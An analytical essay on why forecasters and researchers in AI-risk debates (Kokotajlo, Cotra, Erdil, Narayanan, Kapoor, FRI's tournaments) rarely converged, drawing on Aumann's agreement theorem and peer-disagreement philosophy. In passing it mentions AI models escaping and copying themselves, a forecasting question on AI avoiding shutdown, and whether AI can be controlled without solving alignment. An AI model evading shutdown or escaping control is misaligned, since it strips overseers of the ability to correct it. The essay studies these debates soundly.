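They named transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to something quite different, as the crux. They imagined an AI trained on several kinds of video game that became decent at an entirely new kind after an hour of play. Erdil said that seeing this would move him substantially towards Cotra's view, and Cotra would have moved towards Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo did not consider it a crux for himself. Cotra and Erdil both doubted that AI would get much better at transfer within a few years, so neither could expect the result to bring the other much closer to their own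 view.

Kokotajlo then described a scenario in six stages and asked how likely each of them would think AGI by 2027 after each stage.

| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a bigger model can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: it works in the background as an assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a bigger model plays some new games decently | 70% | 50% | 15% |
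| Late 2025: millions treat it as a colleague | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: it does nearly all the research at its company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Late 2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil would have grown from 44 points to 60 before it suddenly closed. The closing depended on the wording of the fifth stage, which Erdil had taken to mean that AI was running the whole company. He said that if AI was doing only the research, he might hardly raise his estimate.

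Superintelligence did not arrive in late 2026. Kokotajlo had explained by then that the scenario was a thought experiment and that his median at the time had been 2027. Erdil's median scenario was too slow. In it, an AI company might earn about $30 billion a year after ten years, and AI might win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad after five, but both happened within three years.

In comments on the dialogue in early 2025, Erdil reduced his median from 40 years to 30, citing revenue growth as particularly important. He did not reduce it further because progress on working coherently through long tasks had stayed close to the trend he expected. Cotra's estimate had become "substantially shorter", and she placed it near that of a reader who was about halfway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's, which would be about seven years based on their 2023 medians. AI had improved almost twice as fast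 as she expected on tasks that take people a few hours. But she still had no assistant that could book her flights, and said she would have agreed with Kokotajlo if one had appeared too.

Kokotajlo still said 2027 in those comments, but his median had moved to 2030 by November 2025. His estimates and Cotra's therefore seem to have moved toward each other, although the two weren't always forecasting the same event. None of the three gave better transfer as a reason for changing their estimate.

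Kokotajlo and others have repeated the scenario exercise several times. Participants found writing their own median scenario more valuable than the discussion, so later sessions were mostly writing.

### Whether the outside world limits the speed of AI

Cotra and Narayanan returned to the question of transfer in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025). Narayanan argued that AI has to learn to handle unusual cases by doing tasks in real organisations, which takes time, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Cotra feared that companies would train AI on games, code and their own internal work until it was flexible enough to skip most of that learning. Neither gave a probability or a date.

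Narayanan agreed that several results would count against him:

- an AI that learned a practical skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, mostly in a lab
- a general assistant, by 2025 or 2026, that worked well enough for people to want it to book their flights
- an agent that did such tasks reliably but was still too slow and expensive to sell
- evidence from inside AI companies that staff were letting AI lead teams and move large sums of money.

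Cotra did not name an equally specific result that would move her towards his view, though in earlier comments she had counted the lack of useful assistants as some evidence for longer timelines.

Narayanan also said that people should assume every model will be able to escape and copy itself. He would therefore learn little from the best shared crux in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, which was about those abilities.

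Cotra and Narayanan agreed that AI companies should reveal more about how they use AI internally, and that the world is badly prepared for pandemics. Cotra then asked him to imagine a trial in which AI talked high school students through making smallpox. He preferred controlling the necessary materials, but accepted that "some version of a pause" could be justified if the evidence was compelling and no competitive open model was available. He opposed restricting open models in advance because he thought governments would lose legitimacy by taking such drastic action against speculative risks.

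Anthropic's figures on how much of its AI research Claude leads are a small step towards the transparency they wanted. The figures don't show whether staff trust Claude with money or teams, which Narayanan said would change his mind.

### A workshop that found no short-term disagreement

Later in 2025 Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor wrote an article with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who were from the opposite camp. The three had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. According to the AI Futures Project, members of the two teams had already debated at least three times.

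In July, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. The participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop it held that month, describes a disagreement over how to interpret present events. Some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an extension of ordinary software tools.

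Carlini wrote the first draft of Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, and his co-authors revised it until it represented their views. It defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at the level of top humans but faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo's median date for this was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, two to four years later than the dates they had given in April. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, but expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

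Their crux was whether companies can build strong AGI in the lab. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace of development. They accepted that if anyone develops and deploys it within ten years, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. The *AI 2027* authors think it more likely than not that strong AGI will arrive in that time.

It may still be hard to settle. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had argued that people might not know whether AGI has been built, even after it has been. They also explained why the two sides kept naming different cruxes. Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought the main question was whether AI would improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned this because they thought obstacles outside the technology would hold back even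 a self-improving system. They preferred moderated conversations to written rebuttals and had taken part in eight to ten within a year. In these conversations, people could ask stupid questions in private before anyone edited the text for publication.

### How much the shared statements rule out

People can easily sign a statement that is too vague to be wrong. Some, but not all, of the points in the joint article are open to this objection.

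| Shared statement | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | Nothing, since the authors call it only possible |
| AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | Hard to say, as the authors admit |
| Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Sudden effects from weaker AI, though the *AI 2027* authors expect some exceptions |
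| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Its arrival by then, which the authors say major AI companies are predicting |
| The law should make developers disclose their safety measures | Not a forecast, but companies and politicians could reject it |

The first statement already looks sensible, since leading models have reached roughly expert level on MMLU, one of the tests the authors named. But this doesn't favour either side, because Narayanan and Kapoor never thought that high test scores would make jobs easy to automate.

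The objection is strongest for the statement that alignment is unsolved. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that controlling AI without solving alignment doesn't seem particularly hard. The *AI 2027* team expects other controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. Both sides therefore agree that alignment is unsolved but disagree about how much that matters.

None of the four exchanges had a stated test for failure, but two had an implicit one. Karnofsky's summary would have failed if Soares had rejected it, and the 2023 dialogue would have failed if any participant had not approved Habryka's summary. These are low standards, because the participants decide whether to approve the summary. The workshop failed to achieve its aim, and its participants published that as a finding. Other attempts may have broken down without leaving anything to publish, so these four cannot show how often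 the method works.

### Agreement on forecasts and on policy

The two teams expect much the same until about 2029, so if events go as both expect, they will do little to show which team is right. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same difficulty finding a bet. When a reader of the joint article asked what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, the authors said they were still working on measurements that could distinguish their two forecasts.

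Agreement on policy can be useful even if nobody's forecast changes. Both teams want independent auditors to examine powerful systems during training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough technical staff to follow what companies are doing. They also want governments to watch for any company that rapidly improves its AI in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor consider shared policies more important than shared beliefs. They think even these measures will be hard to pass, and that more radical ones have little hope if these fail.

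The list leaves out the policies that divided Cotra and Narayanan, such as pausing development and restricting open models. Kokotajlo's team has since gone well beyond the list. In *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, which delays superintelligence until 2040. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, also looked for aims a divided field could share. They proposed aiming for a world in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and for a global security system stable enough to let people build that world. The five wrote the essay together to make a single argument, so it doesn't record what opposing camps would accept.

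## Why argument moved so few people

Most people in these exchanges listened to opponents they respected, learned to state the opposing case, and kept roughly the estimate they started with. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, rational people cannot knowingly go on disagreeing, so at least one of those conditions must have failed here. Finding out which one helps explain why argument changed so few minds.

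### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a theorem about two people who start with the same probability for an event, called a prior, and revise it by the rules of probability as they learn more. If their revised probabilities, called posteriors, are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. If two people trust each other and share their estimates, those estimates become common knowledge. The theorem fails if each person only knows the other's estimate, but it doesn't require them to know anything about each other's evidence.

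The proof starts with all the possibilities consistent with what is common knowledge. The first person's posterior is the same number whatever private information she might have within that set, so her average posterior over the set is also that number. The same is true of the second person. Both averages cover the same possibilities and use the same prior, so the two numbers are equal.

Aumann illustrated this with a coin of unknown bias, with every possible bias equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each might have made several tosses, the exchange takes longer, because someone who saw three heads and one tail would also say 2/3.

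A longer exchange shows how people can learn from an estimate that doesn't change. Someone draws a number from 1 to 9, and it is 1. She tells Anna only whether it is 1 to 3, 4 to 6, or 7 to 9, and tells Ben only whether it is 1 to 4, 5 to 8, or 9. Both know these rules, and they take turns saying how likely it is that the number is 3 or 4.

| Turn | Speaker | Numbers the speaker thinks possible | Estimate |
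|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | Ben | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Anna | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Ben | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |

Anna can infer from Ben's 1/2 that the number is no higher than 4, but she already knew that, so she repeats her estimate. If the number had been 4, Ben's answer would have made her certain of it. Ben can therefore infer from her repeated estimate that the number is not 4, and he lowers his own estimate to 1/3.

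### How quickly agreement should come

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the number of possibilities is finite. It also showed that two rational people can repeat conflicting estimates for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proved that any finite series of opinions could be the start of a rational exchange, unless one person claims to be certain and the other doesn't agree at once. The main participants in the AI debates did not claim to be certain, so their refusal to move does not by itself prove that anyone was irrational.

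In theory, however, long stubborn exchanges are rare. In the 1982 model, two people almost always need only one step to reach the estimate they would get by pooling their evidence. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* explains why with dice. If each face of a die has a slightly different chance of coming up, you can tell which face someone saw from their exact estimate. For example, a person who says 17.0% must have rolled a six. You can tell much less from human estimates, and Christiano claimed only half a significant figure of precision for his.

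The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspected that real people disagree because reaching agreement would take too much talking. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, then proved himself wrong. Two people with the same prior will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages of order

1 ÷ (δ × ε²)

For a 90% chance of agreeing to within ten percentage points, this is about 1,000 messages, give or take a constant factor. The number does not depend on how much either person knows, and each message can be as short as two bits. Adding people makes the exchange longer, but a network can still reach agreement as long as messages can get from anyone to anyone else.

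Reaching agreement takes much more thinking than talking. In Aaronson's method for people with limited computing power, the work grows exponentially with 1 ÷ (δ³ε⁶), which equals a billion for the same ten points, and he admitted that this was not practical. People with limited minds still have reason to listen to each other, because, as Cowen and Hanson (2004) point out in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, someone who might have reasoned badly should want to average over several people's attempts. They also argue that a small chance of lying or mishearing can justify only a small difference of opinion, so it could not explain a gap of 25 points.

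The direction of disagreement in a rational exchange should also be unpredictable. In an example from Aaronson's *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015), Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. If they share a prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, so he could end up above her as easily as below. Aaronson says mathematicians at a blackboard sometimes swap sides within minutes, whereas people discussing politics at best bargain towards the middle. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters could predict that the experts would stay well above them, so their exchange was not the kind the theorem describes.

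In 2026 a reader asked Aaronson whether two people who knew the work on Aumann's agreement theorem could use it to agree on something like "ai go foom". He replied in *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* that they could certainly try, and that it would work if they shared a prior, were perfectly honest and rational, and had common knowledge of all this. He then asked how often that happens.

### The same proposition

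Two people can only disagree about an event if they mean the same event, and in some of these cases they did not. Ngo gave no probability of doom, so his debate with Yudkowsky had no pair of estimates for the theorem to apply to. In the 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the narrow definition of a catastrophe explained much of the ratio between the two groups' estimates.

Confusion over words made some gaps look larger than they were, but the groups were still far apart when FRI used a broader definition.

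Aaronson adds that vague language could not keep people disagreeing for long if the other conditions held. Two people with the same prior would also assign the same probabilities to each reading of an unclear sentence, and would take the ambiguity into account. People who get stuck on a word therefore probably disagree about something else as well.

### A shared prior

The economist John Harsanyi thought that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann observed that his own theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly. He didn't think such disagreement settled the matter, since these people might suspect each other of biased reasoning.

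At the other extreme, some theorists treat a prior like a taste, which can't be mistaken. Cowen and Hanson object that evidence rarely forces a single conclusion, so if every prior is acceptable, almost every belief is too. Few people would agree that almost any belief their opponents might hold is acceptable.

Hanson has an argument for why priors should be the same, based on where they come from.

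1. Some process, such as genes or upbringing, gave Mary her prior and John his.
2. Mary can ask how likely that process was to give her a different one. Hanson calls her beliefs about this a "pre-prior".
3. Her prior should be what she gets by starting from the pre-prior and learning which prior she received.
4. If she thinks the process could just as easily have given her John's prior and him hers, the two priors should be the same.

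Suppose an AI researcher admits that if he had come to the subject through forecasting tournaments, he would now be a sceptic. If the accident that made him a researcher has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous, he has no reason to prefer his own starting point. Anything he learned from working on AI is information he can share, and a sceptic who trusted him would take it into account.

Aaronson rejected the argument in his paper. He thought children at Sunday school acquire a prior rather than update one they share with everybody else, and that a person's priors are part of what makes them that person. You can work out what you would believe with someone else's prior without adopting it. But he did not think every prior was rational. In his 2015 talk he seemed more sympathetic to Hanson, and advised people to ask whether they would still defend an opinion if they had been born as someone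 else.

Different priors would explain these cases quite well. FRI's two groups disagreed about which side was making the extraordinary claim. In the tournament, participants who feared one kind of disaster tended to fear others, as we would expect if participants differed in how fragile they thought the world was in general.

There are two reasons for doubt. First, the groups made similar forecasts for the near future, so any difference in priors must be mostly about events that have never happened. Second, what looks like a prior may be evidence people have seen but can no longer list. A superforecaster may have seen dozens of alarming predictions fail, and an AI researcher may have seen AI pass dozens of supposed limits. Neither can pass on that experience in an hour's conversation, and nobody in these studies tried to separate it from a true prior.

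### Trust in the other side's reasoning

People usually think they reason better than others do. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. Another survey found that almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Two people who each assume from the start that they are the better judge can disagree forever about anything.

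Cowen and Hanson call such disagreements dishonest because people criticise others for favouring themselves without evidence and then do the same, usually without noticing. They doubted that knowing the theory would help, because the people they knew who had learned it still disagreed all the time. The AI debate supports this doubt. They thanked Yudkowsky and Caplan for comments on their paper, Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008, and Christiano had been Aaronson's student.

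Philosophers call this problem "peer disagreement". According to the equal-weight view, if someone as well informed and careful as you reaches a different answer, you should give their answer as much weight as your own. Suppose two people add up the same column of figures and get different totals. Until they check, neither has a good reason to think the other made the mistake.

This view includes no rule for combining two probabilities. FRI's median sceptic began at 0.1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. The ordinary average is about 12.6%, but the geometric mean of the odds, which FRI used when it needed a compromise, gives about 1.8%. With either method, the median sceptic would have had to raise their estimate at least eighteenfold to follow the view.

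The median sceptic ended at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%. If each median belonged to one person, who moved only out of respect for the other's opinion, the sceptic would have covered 3% of the distance between them, measured in bits, and the concerned participant 5%. Even this overstates the influence of the other side's opinion, since some of the concerned participants were reacting to political news.

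Critics of the equal-weight view say it ignores who reasoned well. If one person assessed the evidence correctly and the other did not, the first has no reason to change their view just because the second made a mistake. Others point out that philosophers disagree about the equal-weight view itself, so its supporters should apparently give it only half their confidence. Some also think a degree of self-trust is valuable in itself, even when it makes a person's beliefs somewhat less accurate.

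Another reply is that people who disagree about everything related to a question have no reason to see each other as peers on it. FRI's groups also disagreed about economic growth, how soon AI would replace humans as the main force in the world, and how far to trust theoretical arguments. So each side could think the other was intelligent and well informed but a poor judge of this subject. But anyone can use the same reasoning to dismiss all of their opponents.

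Yudkowsky makes a different case against deferring to others. In his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he criticises "modest epistemology", which tells people to distrust their own reasoning when it conflicts with the views of experts or peers. He would first ask whether those people have any incentive to get the answer right. He thought that the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was too tight, for example, and that the officials who set it would lose little by being wrong.

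This is a good reason to discount opinions from companies that profit from AI. It is a weaker reason to discount superforecasters, who earned that title by answering shorter-range questions accurately. But nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about the end of the century, so his test gives little support to anyone's authority on that question, including his own. People have to judge the arguments for themselves, and they already disagreed about those.

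### Truth, reputation and loyalty

The theorem also assumes that people are trying to be right. Davis, in *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World*, argues that when people disagree predictably and for a long time, at least one of them is behaving as if they had some other goal. Ordinary bias is enough to cause this, without any lying. Cowen and Hanson list benefits of biased belief, such as that scientists who overrate their own projects work harder on them, and that people who defend an original position can show how clever they are. Several academics told Cowen and Hanson that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest or destroy their identity.

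One reader of Davis's essay objected that two honest people could fail to agree if either wrongly suspected the other of dishonesty. Another said that even sincere people may disagree about what counts as evidence.

Some of the cases do suggest that loyalty to a camp played a part. The most worried participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated how worried others would be. In FRI's later study, each group's most informative question was whether people on its own side would change their minds. Ngo thinks people quote their p(doom) partly to win allies.

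Concern for reputation is a weaker explanation. FRI published the participants' forecasts under invented names in 2023, and many people in the tournament knew their teammates only by usernames, so changing their minds would have done little harm to their reputations, yet they hardly moved. By contrast, Barnett conceded a bet under his own name almost three years early, and Ngo publicly reported moving 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky. People can be loyal to their camp in private too, but fear of embarrassment cannot be the main reason so few people changed their minds.

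### Explanations the cases mostly rule out

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, FRI's research director says the participants in the 2023 study largely understood each other's arguments by the end. He therefore rejects misunderstanding, many people's first guess, as the reason so few changed their minds. In the MIRI conversations, Ngo and Shah also came to understand Yudkowsky better without coming close to agreeing with him. Soares's test of Shah shows that some misunderstanding remained, but correcting misunderstandings had not moved anyone far.

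Karger also doubts that more time would have helped. He says people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the study, and that nothing suggests they would have agreed after 1,000. Most of the concerned group spent less time than he says, but typical sceptics did spend that long and barely changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise kept their main view after a year of moderated conversations. Karger could be wrong, since nobody has tried 1,000 hours, but these results give little reason to think so.

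### Explanations the cases support

The best-supported explanation is that the two sides make similar predictions until late in AI development. Christiano and Yudkowsky could hardly find anything to bet on, and a two-day workshop found no strong disagreement about the near future. Karger says the best short-term crux in FRI's study would be expected to close only about one point of a 25-point gap. The two sides can therefore follow years of news without coming to agree.

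This explains why events did not settle the dispute, but not why argument also failed to. People can change their minds about the distant future without new evidence, just as mathematicians change theirs when they find a mistake in a proof.

Argument may have moved so few people because they give different weight to long chains of reasoning. Suppose two people both think the chance of disaster is 60% if the theoretical case about AI is sound, and 0.1% otherwise. The first gives the case a 40% chance of being sound, and the second gives it 0.1%.

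| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the theoretical case is sound | 40% | 0.1% |
| Overall chance of disaster | 24.1% | 0.16% |
| The same, if a new argument raises the 60% to 90% | 36.1% | 0.19% |

A new argument within the theory raises the first person's estimate by twelve points and barely changes the second's, although both understand and accept it. To change the second person's estimate, an opponent would have to show that this kind of reasoning has worked before. Ngo asked Yudkowsky for such evidence, but Yudkowsky offered few predictions that anyone could check.

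Erdil had a similar doubt about forecasts based on computing power, and FRI's sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments. But FRI did not measure this distrust, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Karger thinks there is significant evidence for both differences in worldview and different expectations about the longer run.

### Explanations the cases cannot tell apart

People also rely on what their own circle believes. The tournament's experts, for example, were much more likely than its superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup. Agreement among ten colleagues is strong evidence if each reached the conclusion independently, but it is worth little more than one opinion if nine of them got it from the tenth. People who hear the same view at work and among friends can easily count it several times.

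FRI's finding that people would follow their own side fits this explanation, but it also fits others. A sceptic may follow superforecasters because they have a good record, because they share the sceptic's prior or because they are allies. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people with no opinion on AI to spend months with one camp or the other, then letting them hear the opposing case. FRI instead chose people who had already taken sides, so its results can't show whether their circles shaped their views or they joined circles that already shared them.

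Finally, people may not have moved because they had not seen enough evidence. Going from 0.1% to 25% takes about 8.4 bits of evidence, meaning evidence about 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The median sceptic said that a yes on METR's question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown would raise their estimate to 1%, about 3.3 bits. A sceptic would need two or three independent surprises of that size to reach the concerned group's estimate, and none had happened as of 2023.

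So it may have been reasonable for both sides to react so little to the news. But by Aumann's reasoning, an opponent's estimate is evidence too. A sceptic who thought the concerned participants were equally good judges and had started from the same prior should have moved a long way on learning that they said 25%. Too little evidence can therefore explain the lack of movement only if one of the other conditions had already failed.

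### Whether convergence was the right measure

It may also be a mistake to judge these exchanges by whether people came closer together. Many participants changed their views a good deal, but they did so in response to events. Barnett, Cotra and Erdil all shortened their timelines as AI improved, although Erdil's remained far from Kokotajlo's.

People who agree on how strongly the evidence supports a claim don't necessarily converge when they see it. Suppose one person gives a claim a 1% chance and another gives it 20%. They then see evidence that both consider four times as likely if the claim is true. The first person should now give the claim about a 4% chance and the second 50%, so the gap between them grows from 19 to about 46 percentage points.

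| | First person | Second person | Gap in points | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1% | 20% | 19 | 4.6 |
| After | 3.9% | 50% | 46 | 4.6 |

Both have responded perfectly, and the gap in percentage points has more than doubled. Measured in bits, it hasn't changed at all.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the review's simplest example, two people each roll a fair die in secret, and both say that the chance of a match is one in six. They agree, but they would know the answer if they told each other what they rolled. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes the same point with two random bits and looks for conditions under which agreement does imply accuracy. Davis warns that when both sides are biased, compromise only caters to their biases. If FRI's groups had split the difference, they would have converged without learning anything about AI.

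The objection is right about timelines but weaker on the risk itself. FRI's two groups almost agreed about how capable AI would be by 2100, but disagreed about whether it would cause a catastrophe. Someone can therefore come to expect advanced AI twenty years sooner without changing their mind about the risk of catastrophe.

A fairer test would be whether people change their views as much as they said they would. Christiano said in advance how much an Olympiad gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, but he does not appear to have published a new figure since that happened in 2025.
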